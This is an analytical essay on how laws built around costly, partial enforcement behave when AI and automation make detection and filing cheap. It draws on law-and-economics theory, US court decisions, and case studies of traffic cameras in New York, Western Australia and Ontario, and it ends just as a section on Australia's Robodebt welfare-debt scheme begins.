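# Laws that depend on costly enforcement, and what happens when AI makes it cheap

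## Why many laws depend on enforcement being costly

Enforcing a law means finding out that someone has broken it, proving it, and bringing the matter before an official or a court. Each step takes time and money, and in many fields the cost is high enough that most breaches go unpunished and most possible claims never reach a court. This is often a defect, but many laws also rely on it. Legislators write rules more broadly than they mean them, set penalties well above the harm done, and fund a limited number of judges and inspectors. This works tolerably because only a small share of breaches is pursued. Software has been making enforcement cheaper for decades, and AI systems that read camera images, search records and draft legal papers are making it cheaper still. Whether a law keeps working as enforcement gets cheaper depends on what role the cost played.

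On a road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, a driver at 53 breaks the law just as a driver at 80 does, but expects to pass a police car without trouble and usually does. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) includes police overlooking minor traffic infractions among its standard examples of official tolerance. The rule on the books is what the text of a law forbids, here any speed above 50, while the rule in practice is what officials punish, which on most roads starts some way above the posted limit. Drivers know both rules and follow the one in practice. The American jurist Roscoe Pound drew much the same distinction in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action".

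Enforcement friction keeps the two apart. It is the time, money and effort needed to detect a breach, prove it, and file or pursue a claim. Part of it is detection, which covers finding the breach, identifying who committed it and collecting the evidence. The rest is filing, which covers everything after that, from the first form to the last hearing.

Speed limits are hard to enforce almost entirely because speeding is hard to detect. An officer with a measuring device has to be on the road when the driver speeds. For a broken contract, the difficulty is in filing a lawsuit. Landes and Posner observe that victims of a breach of contract know who broke it and victims of car accidents usually know who the other driver was, but burglary victims rarely know the burglar. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use the same observation to explain why victims enforce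 contract and accident law while the state takes on crimes that need investigation. Even a victim who has all the facts may not sue. Landes and Posner's example is a price-fixing conspiracy that overcharges many buyers by a little each. The total harm may be large, but no single buyer has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit.

### What friction does

Friction lets officials ignore conduct that a rule forbids by accident. Landes and Posner argue that rules almost always forbid more than their makers wanted to forbid. Legislators can't foresee every case, and the more precisely they describe the forbidden conduct, the more loopholes they open, so they write broadly and leave enforcers to decide which breaches to ignore. Building inspectors ignore code violations when acting on them would stop new construction in cities, and air traffic controllers let airlines depart from overly strict rules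 on the spacing of landings. Officials who cannot pursue every breach have to choose, and they can leave the harmless ones alone. Pursuing only some known or discoverable breaches, by choice or for lack of resources, is called selective enforcement. Friction doesn't ensure that officials choose well, and they can use the same discretion to go after an enemy.

The cost of bringing a claim also screens out weak claims, but only crudely, because it filters claims by whether they pay, which overlaps only partly with merit. Suppose a claim has a one in twenty chance of winning $10,000, so that it is worth $500 on average. If drafting, filing and arguing it costs $2,000, a sensible person drops it. The same cost also keeps out a claim with a nine in ten chance of winning $300, which is worth $270 on average. If the cost falls to $50, both claims become worth filing. Some of the weak ones will succeed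 without ever persuading a judge, because settling can cost a defendant less than fighting the case.

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger thezvi calls obstacles of this kind "load bearing". The essay argues that lawsuits are slow, annoying and expensive, that the whole system assumes this, and that rights that exist on paper but make little practical sense would become real threats if AI handled the filings. Landes and Posner described a similar problem decades earlier. They wrote that if the law gave each claim to whoever filed first, people would spend their time drafting thin complaints against large corporations and then wait for a competent investigator to buy them out.

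The cost of enforcement also keeps caseloads within adjudication capacity, the number of disputes that judges, tribunals or officials can decide with proper attention in a given time. Capacity grows slowly because it depends mostly on trained people and their hours. Imagine a tribunal that can decide 5,000 cases a year in a region where 200,000 people a year acquire a valid claim. If one in forty brings it, the tribunal keeps up. If one in four does, 50,000 cases arrive, and the judges must either give each a tenth of the usual attention or watch the backlog grow by 45,000 a year. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. thezvi expects that courts could break under such a strain and doubts that cheaper AI-assisted defence would do enough to prevent it. The essay offers reasoning but no caseload figures. Its point about defence seems right for judges, since a defendant who can answer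 cheaply gives them more to read.

Courts' capacity need not stay fixed. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, notes that some US federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. It is less clear whether cases get proper attention when opinions are drafted faster.

### Penalties that assume most people escape

Costly enforcement also affects the size of penalties. The modern analysis starts with the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which asks "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?", a question Becker admitted sounded strange. Because catching people costs money, the best number of uncaught offenders is above zero, and the penalty has to be larger to make up for those who get away.

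Polinsky and Shavell set out the steps. A person gains some amount from an act that harms others and faces a fine if the authorities catch them. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Someone indifferent to risk goes ahead when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, while society is better off if they go ahead only when the gain exceeds the harm. The two conditions match when the expected penalty equals the harm, which gives

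fine = harm / probability of detection

Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Becker with making it prominent.

Suppose a breach does $100 of harm and the authorities catch one in fifty. The formula gives a fine of $100 divided by 1/50, or $5,000. For every fifty breaches, the state collects $5,000 on average, which equals the total harm. If a machine then catches every breach and the legislature doesn't change the fine, the expected penalty per breach rises from $100 to $5,000, fifty times the harm. Someone who commits the breach once a week would go from paying about $5,200 a year on average to owing $260,000.

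The effect extends to people who are never fined. Someone with a good reason to break the rule, worth $300 to them, would have broken it at the old odds of being caught. Under the theory, that is the right outcome because the gain exceeds the harm. If a $5,000 fine is certain, they obey the rule.

Becker concluded that if catching offenders costs nothing, the authorities should catch all of them and set the fine equal to the harm, which in the example means cutting it from $5,000 to $100. If catching them costs something but the authorities still catch everyone, the fine should equal the harm plus the cost of catching them. Becker mentions a cartoon in which a police car carries a sign pricing each mile over the limit at $5 and inviting drivers to pick a speed they can afford. Prices that low work only if every speeder pays, whereas real traffic law has tended to combine larger fines with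 patchy collection.

That pattern has an economic explanation. Raising a fine costs the state little and hiring police costs a lot, so a legislature can get the same deterrence for less money with a high fine and few officers. In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model, the best fine is the largest an offender can pay, the detection rate is low, and the state should tolerate some breaches that do more harm than good because stopping them would cost too much. The result is weaker if people dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin is then a burden in itself. In both versions, the high penalty substitutes for detection. When a machine does the detecting, the reason for the high penalty goes away, but the penalty remains until a legislature changes it.

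Few legislators can have calculated a fine this way, and the theory concerns what a penalty should be, which may differ from how anyone arrived at one. The argument needs only the weaker claim that whoever set a penalty while most offenders escaped found it acceptable at those odds. The old expected penalty may also have been far too low. If the fine for the same $100 harm were only $200, then at one chance in fifty of being caught, the expected penalty would be $4. Certain detection would raise it to $200, which is twice the harm but proportionally much closer to it than $4. Whether cheap detection improves a law therefore depends on how far the penalty exceeded the harm to begin with.

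Damages in private lawsuits raise the same issue. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are sums on top of compensation, for deterrence only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A judge or jury sets these damages after the event and can, at least in principle, consider how likely escape was. Statutory damages are instead a sum per breach that the legislature fixes in advance, owed without proof of the actual loss. They suit harms that are real but small or hard to measure, because claimants avoid an expensive argument about the loss and can recover enough to make suing worthwhile. But the total grows with the number of breaches. At $500 a breach, a company that sends 10,000 unlawful messages owes $5 million, even if no recipient lost any money. While few recipients sued, hardly anyone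 had to consider whether that total was appropriate.

### Enforcers who keep the money

The argument so far depends on the enforcer wanting roughly what the legislature wants. Private enforcement, in which private parties enforce a law by bringing claims and keep some or all of the proceeds, brings in people with other aims. For centuries England had no public prosecutors, and Parliament and the towns paid bounties or shared fines with whoever secured a conviction. This practice faded in the nineteenth century. In 1974 Becker and the economist George Stigler proposed something close to a revival, in which private firms would investigate and prosecute offences, keep the whole fine when they won, and pay the defendant's legal costs when they lost.

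Landes and Posner replied with a model of what such firms would do. A legislature that raises a fine from $100 to $5,000 does so to spend less on policing, and a public agency can cut its policing accordingly. A private firm hires more investigators instead, because each conviction now pays fifty times as much. Firms keep entering the business until the average conviction costs as much as the fine pays, so with a $5,000 fine the industry spends $5,000 to punish $100 of harm. Landes and Posner call this the overenforcement theorem. The chance of punishment rises with the fine under private enforcement, whereas it falls under well-run public enforcement.

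Landes and Posner use the same model to consider a change in procedure that makes convictions more expensive. If the fine stays the same, enforcement firms cut back and the probability of punishment falls. By the same logic, a new technology that makes convictions cheaper draws in more firms and raises the probability of punishment, and nobody in the industry has a reason to ask for a lower fine.

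Landes and Posner's other main result concerns rules that forbid too much. Suppose one rule covers two activities, one harmful and the other caught by accident, with the same fine and the same cost of proof for both. An agency can pursue the harmful activity and leave the other alone. A private firm would earn the same from either, so it would pursue any breach it expected to bring in more than it cost. Landes and Posner point to private antitrust suits, some of which fit the loose wording of the statutes but work against their purpose, and still often win large judgments.

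Landes and Posner doubt each of several remedies. Making the losing side pay the winner's costs discourages doubtful claims, but it doesn't help a defendant who plainly did something the rule should never have forbidden, because that defendant loses. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes effort and opens loopholes. Letting judges refuse to apply foolish rules might work, though it moves the discretion from the agency to the court. When enforcement is cheap, this last remedy looks weaker than it did in 1974, because a judge can refuse a foolish claim only after it has taken up some of the court's time.

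The case for public discretion has a weakness, which is that agencies can abuse it. Landes and Posner cite then-recent disclosures that the US government enforced tax law more harshly against political opponents than against supporters. They concede that private enforcement would end that abuse, since a firm cares only about the fine. They trust annual budget hearings, juries and judicial doctrines to keep agencies mostly honest, "on what little evidence we have". That trust is more open to challenge than the other half of the argument, which is that firms paid from fines have a constant reason not to use any discretion.

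The US Internal Revenue Service had repeatedly told Congress that more spending on enforcement would bring in far more than it cost, and Congress had kept refusing the money. Landes and Posner think the refusal makes sense, because a tight budget stops a public agency from behaving like a profit-seeking one. But a budget restrains an agency only while enforcement costs something. With the right software, the money that once paid for catching one breach in fifty may pay for catching all fifty, and the agency would then need another reason to hold back.

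Private enforcement does little harm of this kind where victims own their claims, know whom to sue and recover roughly what they lost. These conditions hold in most of contract and accident law, which is why Landes and Posner think society is sensible to leave those fields to private suits. Problems arise when enforcers keep penalties that exceed the harm done.

### Scarcity in the reasoning of the courts

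American judges have openly relied on the fact that officials cannot enforce everything. The US Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) began when prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to act against the states. The drugs were approved for medical purposes but not for executions, so the prisoners argued that the states were breaking federal law. They wanted the agency to put warnings on the drugs, seize them from prisons and recommend prosecutions. They were relying on the wording of a rule about safe and effective medicine to cover a use that lawmakers had probably never considered.

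The FDA refused, saying that it doubted it had authority and that in any case it acted against unapproved uses only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. An appeals court held the refusal unlawful, and the Supreme Court reversed without a dissenting vote. It held that courts should presume they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. "An agency generally cannot act against each technical violation of the statute," Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court, so it must weigh whether its resources are best spent on one violation or another, whether it is likely to win, and whether it has the means to act at all. The drug statute itself also excused officials from reporting minor violations for prosecution when they believed a written notice would serve the public interest.

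Congress can limit the presumption by setting enforcement priorities or removing an agency's discretion altogether, as it did in a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate complaints about union elections and sue if they prove well founded. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce, while deferring to an agency that was choosing how to allocate finite resources. If resources no longer limited enforcement, his main reason for deferring would disappear.

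The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Texas* (2023), an immigration case. A September 2021 memorandum had told immigration officers which people to arrest and deport first, because the government lacked the resources to remove all of the more than 11 million people it could legally deport, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court. Texas and Louisiana sued, but eight of the nine justices found that the states had no standing, the right to bring the case. *United States v. Texas and Discretion in Arrest and Prosecution* (Welty, 2023), a commentary from the University of North Carolina, highlights the majority's remark that the executive branch "invariably lacks the resources to arrest and prosecute every violator". Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, observed that five administrations in a row over 27 years had set priorities for the same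 reason, and called the shortage "a constant", as quoted by the Constitutional Law Reporter. Justice Alito, the only dissenter, complained that the ruling left the states even more helpless.

Scarcity is one reason among several in both decisions, and the others would still apply if enforcement were cheap. The *Heckler* opinion treats the fact that an agency uses no force against anyone when it declines to act as a ground for leaving it alone. The *Texas* majority also relied on the president's constitutional authority over prosecutions and on a 1973 precedent that nobody has a legal interest in the prosecution of someone else. So the doctrine would probably stand, but officials would lose their easiest explanation for inaction, which is that they could not get to the case. An agency that had the evidence, the completed form and the means to send it would have to say why it chose not to.

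Kolt argues that detection and enforcement have only ever been partial because people and their organisations can handle only so much. AI agents working at superhuman speed could, in Kolt's view, make it possible for the first time to find and penalise even the most minor infractions. Kolt expects this change to be for the worse, largely because of its effect on protest and legal reform. The prediction concerns systems more capable and independent than those now in use, but parts of it require much simpler technology. A camera that reads number plates removes the work of detecting violations, and a program that fills in a court form removes the work of pursuing them, each for one kind of rule.

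Enforcement costs have already fallen for three kinds of enforcer, which those costs had restrained in different ways. The state, which issues traffic fines and reclaims welfare payments, has discretion and a budget, and may also come to value the revenue. Firms that sue for profit over patents, copyrights, privacy breaches or unpaid debts treat each breach as a possible source of income, and cost was often the main thing that stopped them from pursuing more. Ordinary claimants, such as customers with a small grievance or people who cannot afford a lawyer, were mostly kept from bringing claims at all, including many good ones.

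## Traffic cameras in New York, Western Australia and Ontario

New York City has fined speeding drivers by camera since 2014. Western Australia began issuing fines in October 2025 from photographs that AI software searches for loose seatbelts and mobile phones. Ontario, Canada, allowed its cities to run speed cameras, then banned the cameras in 2025. In all three places, cameras replaced the officer who had to be on the road at the right moment, and the chance of being fined for a breach rose sharply while the rules stayed the same.

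### From image to fine

In New York, a roadside unit measures vehicles' speed with the same radar and laser technology that police use. If a vehicle is more than ten miles per hour over the limit, the unit photographs it and its number plate. A technician from the city's transport department checks the images and, if they confirm the reading, sends a notice of liability to the registered owner. The camera doesn't photograph the driver, so the owner has to pay regardless of who was driving. Owners can contest the notice before an administrative law judge online, by post or in person. This account comes from NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024), which mentions no AI.

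Radar can't detect an unfastened seatbelt, so Western Australia uses cameras, some on trailers and some fixed above freeways, that photograph the cabin of each car from above. According to WA Government's *Safety cameras*, AI software examines every image and permanently deletes those in which it finds nothing suspicious. At least two people then independently review each remaining image before anyone decides on a fine. No police force could have paid people to do the initial screening. NSW Government's *Buckle up* reports that New South Wales, which runs similar cameras, checked 140 million vehicles in a year and found that more than 99% of drivers and passengers were complying. Without the software, human reviewers would have spent nearly all their time on images that showed no offence.

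In a police stop, the officer chooses one car out of many, hears the driver's explanation at the roadside, and can let the driver go with a warning. Adrian Warner, Western Australia's Road Safety Commissioner, acknowledged the change in Wynne (2026), *WA drivers reeling after passengers caught out by AI-powered safety cameras*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC: "the officer has discretion. That doesn't apply to the cameras." People do check each fine in both New York and Western Australia, but only to see whether the image shows a breach. A reviewer can reject a blurred number plate but has no way of knowing that the driver was rushing someone to hospital. People still use discretion mainly when they decide what the machine should count as a breach and when a driver asks for a review.

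Design decisions can greatly change the outcome. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone on a program to issue mock speeding tickets. The car's speed and the speed limits were both plain numbers, yet the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A speed limit doesn't specify how much leeway to allow, or whether ten minutes of steady speeding is one offence or several hundred. Results still varied, though less, among programmers given a specification that had gone through legal review. The programmers had no legal training and nobody had to pay the tickets, so the experiment shows how many interpretations a simple rule allows, and a real agency would probably rule out the most extreme ones.

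New York gives drivers leeway through its ten-mile-an-hour margin, but Western Australia's cameras raised the question of how to count repeated offences. A driver named Tom told the ABC that seven notices had arrived on one day in February 2026. Tom habitually wore the seatbelt under one arm and passed the same camera every day on the way to work. With a further fine for a passenger, Tom had 36 demerit points, three times the number at which a driver loses their licence. An officer would have stopped the car on the first morning, and Tom would have had a chance to fix the habit before the next day.

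### Fewer crashes in New York

The best evidence that cameras make streets safer comes from *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025), a study of about 2,000 cameras that New York switched on between 2014 and 2023. The study combined records of 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. It used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in collisions near a camera after it came on and subtracts the change over the same period in places without one. The remainder is the estimated effect of the camera.

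Collisions fell by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%. Over the first seven months, they fell by a total of 30% and 16%. These totals match the monthly averages if each month's fall builds on the last, since seven successive falls of 5% leave collisions at about 70% of their starting level. Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025), a summary from one of the authors' universities, adds that the effect applies within 900 feet of intersections and that speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month.

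The method assumes that places with and without cameras would have changed in the same way if no cameras had been installed. That may not hold here, because New York law directs cameras to places with bad speed and crash records, and a street picked after an unusually bad year will often improve even without a camera. The gradual rollout helps, since streets that got cameras later can serve as a comparison for streets that got them earlier, and the city chose both for similar reasons. The paper also lists other limits. It covers only one city, the cameras operate only in school zones, and the collision data include only crashes reported to the police.

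Gao, Ozbay and colleagues at New York University found a smaller effect when they followed more than 1,800 cameras from 2019 to 2021 and modelled the time between crashes instead of counting them. Crashes fell by 14% and speeding violations by 75%, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*. Most cameras had a strong effect within six months, but at a small group of sites they made little difference at first, and speeding there then rose sharply during the pandemic.

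The city's own figure is 14%, for injuries and deaths combined. On stretches of road that gained a camera in 2022, casualties fell by 3% between 2021 and 2023, while they rose by 11% on control stretches, which were parts of the same roads more than a quarter of a mile from any camera. This comparison overstates the cameras' benefit if drivers brake for them and speed up afterwards, and understates it if drivers slow down along the whole road.

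NYC DOT also reports that speeding at camera locations has fallen by 94%, based on the average number of notices each camera issued per day, which fell from 124 in 2014 to 8 in 2023. But the city had 21 cameras in 2014 and 2,277 in 2023. If the earliest cameras went to the worst streets, the average would have dropped as the programme spread to quieter ones, even if no driver had slowed down. The 75% from New York University is a safer guide because it comes from tracking the same sites over time. Violations at night and on weekends also fell after the cameras began to operate around the clock in August 2022. Total violations nearly doubled within a month, but night and weekend violations fell by 40% over the next two years.

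### A $50 fine with no points

A New York camera fine is $50, however fast the car was going and however many fines its owner already has. Paying late adds $25. The fine puts no points on anyone's licence and doesn't affect insurance. A speeding summons from a police officer costs between $90 and $600 for a first offence, plus an $88 state surcharge, and brings between 4 and 11 points. Where the limit is 25 miles per hour, the city's default, a driver gets no camera notice until 36. In 2023, 97% of notices went to vehicles between 11 and 20 miles per hour over the limit.

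This is roughly the adjustment that follows from Becker's theory, a small penalty because escape is unlikely. The small penalty is enough for most drivers. Of the nearly 2.5 million vehicles that received a notice in 2023, 74% received only one or two, while about 12,000, or one in two hundred, received more than twenty. When NYC DOT (2025) announced the report, it put the risk of a fatal or severe crash for this last group at five times that of the ordinary driver. In the report's own figures, the risk is more than fifty times as high for vehicles with 30 notices.

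A driver who gets 21 notices a year pays $1,050 in fines, which is close to the arrangement in the cartoon Becker described, where drivers choose a speed they can afford. The city has concluded that a flat fine will not change these drivers' behavior, and it wants the power to fit their cars with a device that stops them exceeding the posted limit. The ordinary fine would stay at $50, and only drivers whose records show they need the device would get one. The police could hardly have singled out these drivers when they caught each of them only once in a while.

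Drivers have also found that they can avoid a fine if the camera can't read their plate. In the early years technicians rejected about 10% of the events the cameras recorded, for reasons such as bad weather or a passing ambulance. In 2023 they rejected 45%, and about two-thirds of those rejections were because of covered, defaced, fake or missing plates. Those plates accounted for more than three million rejected events that year, while the city issued 5.9 million notices. Although detecting a speeding car now costs almost nothing, identifying its owner has become harder. The drivers who escape this way may include some of the most dangerous, since they have the most fines to avoid.

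### Seatbelt fines in Western Australia

Western Australia cautioned drivers for eight months before it began fining them on 8 October 2025. During that time it sent out 114,000 caution notices for seatbelts alone, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* (2026). In the first month of fines, the cameras led to 31,855 fines worth about A$13 million, including 12,288 for mobile phones, 10,285 for seatbelts and 9,282 for speeding, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras catch WA's dangerous drivers*. A phone offence carries a fine of at least A$500 and three demerit points, and a seatbelt offence carries at least A$550 and four points. Drivers with a full licence lose it at twelve points. After a year the state had fined 300,000 drivers, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026).

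The in-cabin offences that cameras detect are mostly seatbelts worn incorrectly. The clearest figures come from New South Wales, where a report by the motoring organisation NRMA found that seatbelt fines rose by 2,357% in 2024-25, to 132,755. That implies about 5,400 fines the year before. Cameras detected 126,728 of the 2024-25 total, leaving roughly 6,000 from police and other sources, about as many as before. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports that 88% of the camera fines were for wearing the belt incorrectly and 12% for not wearing one. According to the New South Wales government, nearly two-thirds of the fines for incorrect use went to drivers whose passengers were at fault.

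Western Australia's seat belt law had long covered a sash tucked under an arm, but an officer at the roadside could seldom see it. The offence matters because a belt protects people only if it is worn correctly, and a fifth of those who died in crashes on the state's roads over the past five years were not wearing one. Drivers there mostly object to being punished for something a passenger did during the trip. They must make sure that everyone in the car is properly belted, and the road safety minister, Reece Whitby, has said that the law has always put this duty on them.

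Lisa Taylor, a mother in Perth, told the ABC that she had fastened her 11-year-old daughter's seatbelt before driving home from a holiday. More than two hours into the drive, the girl slipped an arm out of the belt and a camera caught it. Taylor received a A$500 fine and eight demerit points. She said she could hardly have braked or swerved across a freeway to fix the belt, and she thought a word from an officer would have taught her daughter more. Whitby conceded "some sympathy" for drivers who have to watch the road instead of their passengers.

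The delay between offence and notice made this worse. Roger Cook, the state's premier, said that people were often penalised "once, twice or three times" before they knew of the first fine. A penalty can only deter someone who knows about it, so the second and third fines deterred nobody. The state waived some of them.

Drivers seem to be adjusting. Whitby compared the 114,000 cautions with the 53,000 seatbelt fines that followed, but the caution period was longer. The monthly rate fell by about 40%, which is still large. New South Wales reported a 60% drop in offences in the first year of fines. Whitby has said he has "no doubt" that the cameras have saved lives. He may be right, but counts of offences don't measure deaths, and Western Australia has nothing yet comparable to New York's collision studies.

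### Two percentages for the same fines

Between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026 the state issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, worth more than A$29 million. Drivers asked for a review of 3,381 of them and had 2,043 cancelled, according to WhichCar, a motoring site. Opponents of the cameras pointed to the 60% success rate. Whitby replied that less than 4% of all the fines had been withdrawn, and took this as proof that "the vast majority of fines are accurate" (Bunch, *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*).

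Both percentages are correct. The 2,043 cancelled fines are 60% of the 3,381 that drivers contested and 3.8% of the 53,890 that the state issued. Nobody reviewed the other 50,509 fines, so neither percentage shows how many of them would have been upheld. If all of those drivers deserved their fines, the error rate is 3.8%. If they would have won as often as the drivers who contested, the rate is 60%, and the state should have cancelled more than 32,000 fines. The true rate is probably well between the two, since people with a good case are more likely to contest a fine.

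Some people with a good case certainly didn't complain. Olarni Brown, a newly qualified driver, was fined over a passenger's belt and lost her licence for three months. She told the ABC that she couldn't afford to challenge it. Enforcement had become easier for the state, but challenging a fine was no easier for drivers. 4x4 Australia reported that a review could take up to 20 business days.

The department cancelled many fines even though the images were accurate, because several had arrived in quick succession. A cancelled fine therefore doesn't always mean the camera or the reviewers were wrong. This may explain how the department could tell the *Herald* that 99% of infringements were correct while withdrawing 3.8% of the seatbelt fines. To learn the real error rate, the state would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of uncontested fines, looking at the circumstances as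 well as the image.

New York's statistics need the same caution. Owners contest only about 3% of notices. In 2023 judges dismissed 14% of those that went to a hearing and reduced the fine in another 7%. The city says that 99.7% of all notices ended in a finding of guilt "either by plea or adjudication", but that includes everyone who paid without a hearing. Because the fine is $50 and carries no points, many people would pay a mistaken one rather than spend a morning disputing it, which makes errors harder to notice.

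The share of withdrawn fines in Western Australia has since grown. Later in 2026 WhichCar reported that about 5,700 of more than 81,000 seatbelt fines, or 7%, had been overturned after drivers disputed them. Police prosecutors were dropping hundreds of cases because they could not prove that drivers knew their passengers were not wearing their seatbelts properly. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction where a driver put up a reasonable defence. The photograph shows where the belt was but not what the driver knew, and this gap comes to light only when a driver contests the fine. In Freeman (2026), *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, Julie Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokesperson, asked what the government had to say to the thousands who paid.

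Canberra's government discovered that the legal instrument authorising its cameras covered mobile phones but not seatbelts, which put about 13,000 fines in doubt. Some 6,500 drivers had already paid, and the authorities treat those cases as settled and the demerit points as still in force. Courts had upheld all 20 of the seatbelt offences that drivers contested, so the images may well have been sound. The omission might once have spoiled a handful of police cases, but with cameras it affected thousands of people before anyone noticed it.

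### Ontario switches its cameras off

Ontario's cities could use speed cameras in school zones and community safety zones. Doug Ford, the premier, called them a "cash grab" and announced in September 2025 that the province would ban them and fund speed bumps and other physical measures instead. Toronto's cameras were gone in November. By April 2025, someone had cut down the camera on Parkside Drive, a busy road beside a large park, for the fourth time in recent months by campaigners' count.

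A report to Toronto's council in June 2026 compared speeds before and after the province removed speed cameras. Speeds had risen at 101 of the 104 places with comparable data, and the share of vehicles at least 11 kilometres per hour over the limit had risen from 2% to 8.1% (The Canadian Press, *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras*, 2026). Speeding by at least 16 kilometres per hour over the limit had risen by nearly 400% (Wilson, *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent*, 2026). On Parkside Drive, the number of vehicles travelling at 60 kilometres per hour or more was up by more than 500% in July 2026 (Wilson, *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%*, 2026).

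The rise from 2% to 8.1% means that about six more drivers in every hundred are speeding by that margin, though more than nine in ten still are not. The comparison is between two periods at the same places, so it could also reflect a change in driving across the whole city. The data cover speeds but not yet crashes. Even so, an increase at 97% of sites and a fourfold rise in the share of faster drivers are hard to put down to chance, and the timing fits.

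The New York studies measure what happens when cameras are turned on, while Toronto's figures cover what happened after they were turned off. Toronto drivers who had kept to the limit for years went back to driving faster within months, which suggests that much of the improvement lasts only as long as the threat of a fine.

### Whether small penalties win acceptance

The size of the penalty and how much leeway drivers get could explain why the public accepts some camera schemes and revolts against others. On this view, people resent heavy fines for small slips more than they resent being detected. The contrast between New York and Western Australia fits. New York City's cameras issued almost twenty times as many notices in 2023 as Western Australia's did in their first year, though the city has less than three times as many people. If detection itself caused resentment, New Yorkers should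 be angrier. Yet the state legislature expanded New York's scheme in 2014, 2019 and 2022, although it also let the authorisation lapse in summer 2018, which shut off most of the cameras for several weeks.

Legislators' votes are only a rough measure of what drivers think. Half of New York's notices go to vehicles registered outside the city, and many poorer New Yorkers don't own a car, so many voters benefit from safer streets without being fined. In Western Australia, where most people drive, a similar scheme might have met more resistance even with a A$50 fine.

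Western Australia's cameras detect both phone and seatbelt offences, which carry almost the same penalty. In the first month they produced more phone fines than seatbelt fines, but the loudest complaints have been about seatbelts, especially passengers' seatbelts. Drivers can always leave a phone alone, but they can't always control a child in the next seat. So it matters whether the person fined could have avoided the offence, as well as how large the fine is. New York's ten-mile margin helps with both, because a driver doing 36 in a 25 zone can see it on the speedometer. Western Australia could have allowed a similar margin. Ross Taylor, who coordinates a group campaigning against the fines, has argued for a warning or no penalty when a passenger is buckled in but has let the sash slip.

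Ontario is harder to explain this way, because its camera tickets also went to the vehicle's owner and carried no licence points, as in New York, yet the province banned the cameras. Ford's complaint was about money. Taylor makes the same accusation in Western Australia, telling reporters that leniency over slipped sashes would have cut yearly revenue from about A$50 million to A$8 million. NYC DOT pays its camera contractors no share of the fines and sends the proceeds to the city's general budget, on the grounds that a safety programme funded by fines comes to depend on them. Western Australia puts all the fine money into a road safety fund, which sounds more virtuous but creates that dependence. New York's cameras still brought in about $400 million more than they cost between 2014 and 2023, which a hostile politician could also call a cash grab.

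A small fine and a generous margin seem to make a camera scheme easier to live with, but Ontario shows that they don't guarantee its survival. Western Australia may be a better test. Whitby has ordered a review of all traffic penalties, which he expects to finish in 2027, and Warner wants the people issuing fines to have more flexibility. If the state softens the seatbelt penalties and keeps the cameras, the reaction will show how much of the anger was about the size of the penalties.

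Western Australia is meanwhile adding cameras. Ahead of new fines that were due to start on 1 December 2026, *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), from the Perth radio station 6PR, included Taylor's estimate of 85,000 seatbelt fines so far in a state where 98% of people comply. Taylor's group took its slogan, "robo-debt on wheels", from the automated scheme that had pursued Australian welfare recipients for debts. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a driver who disputes a fine can look at a photograph.

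## Australia's Robodebt scheme and automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme through which Australia's federal government, between July 2015 and November 2019, reclaimed money from people it believed had been overpaid welfare. For most of that time, software compared tax records with benefit records to find supposed overpayments, calculated the debts and issued the demands. The calculation was unlawful, and the government has since refunded or cancelled the debts based on it.

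### One mismatch in fourteen

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount falls as a recipient's earnings in that fortnight rise. Recipients report their own earnings. Some under-report on purpose, and honest mistakes are common because pay periods often don't line up with benefit fortnights. For years the Department of Human Services (DHS) looked for both kinds of error by comparing what recipients had reported with what their employers had told the Australian Taxation Office.

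Computers made the comparison, so mismatches were easy to find, but establishing whether one meant a debt took staff time. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation and, if there was none, required the employer to give more specific payment information. DHS did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The overview to the Royal Commission's final report, which appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the process. The planners of Robodebt counted 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, or nearly 290,000 a year, so officers had been checking roughly one mismatch in fourteen.

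The government's 2015 budget included welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing the rest of these mismatches. The savings depended on handling nearly every case without staff. The online system became fully operational in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of cases officers had previously reviewed in a year.

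### Income averaging

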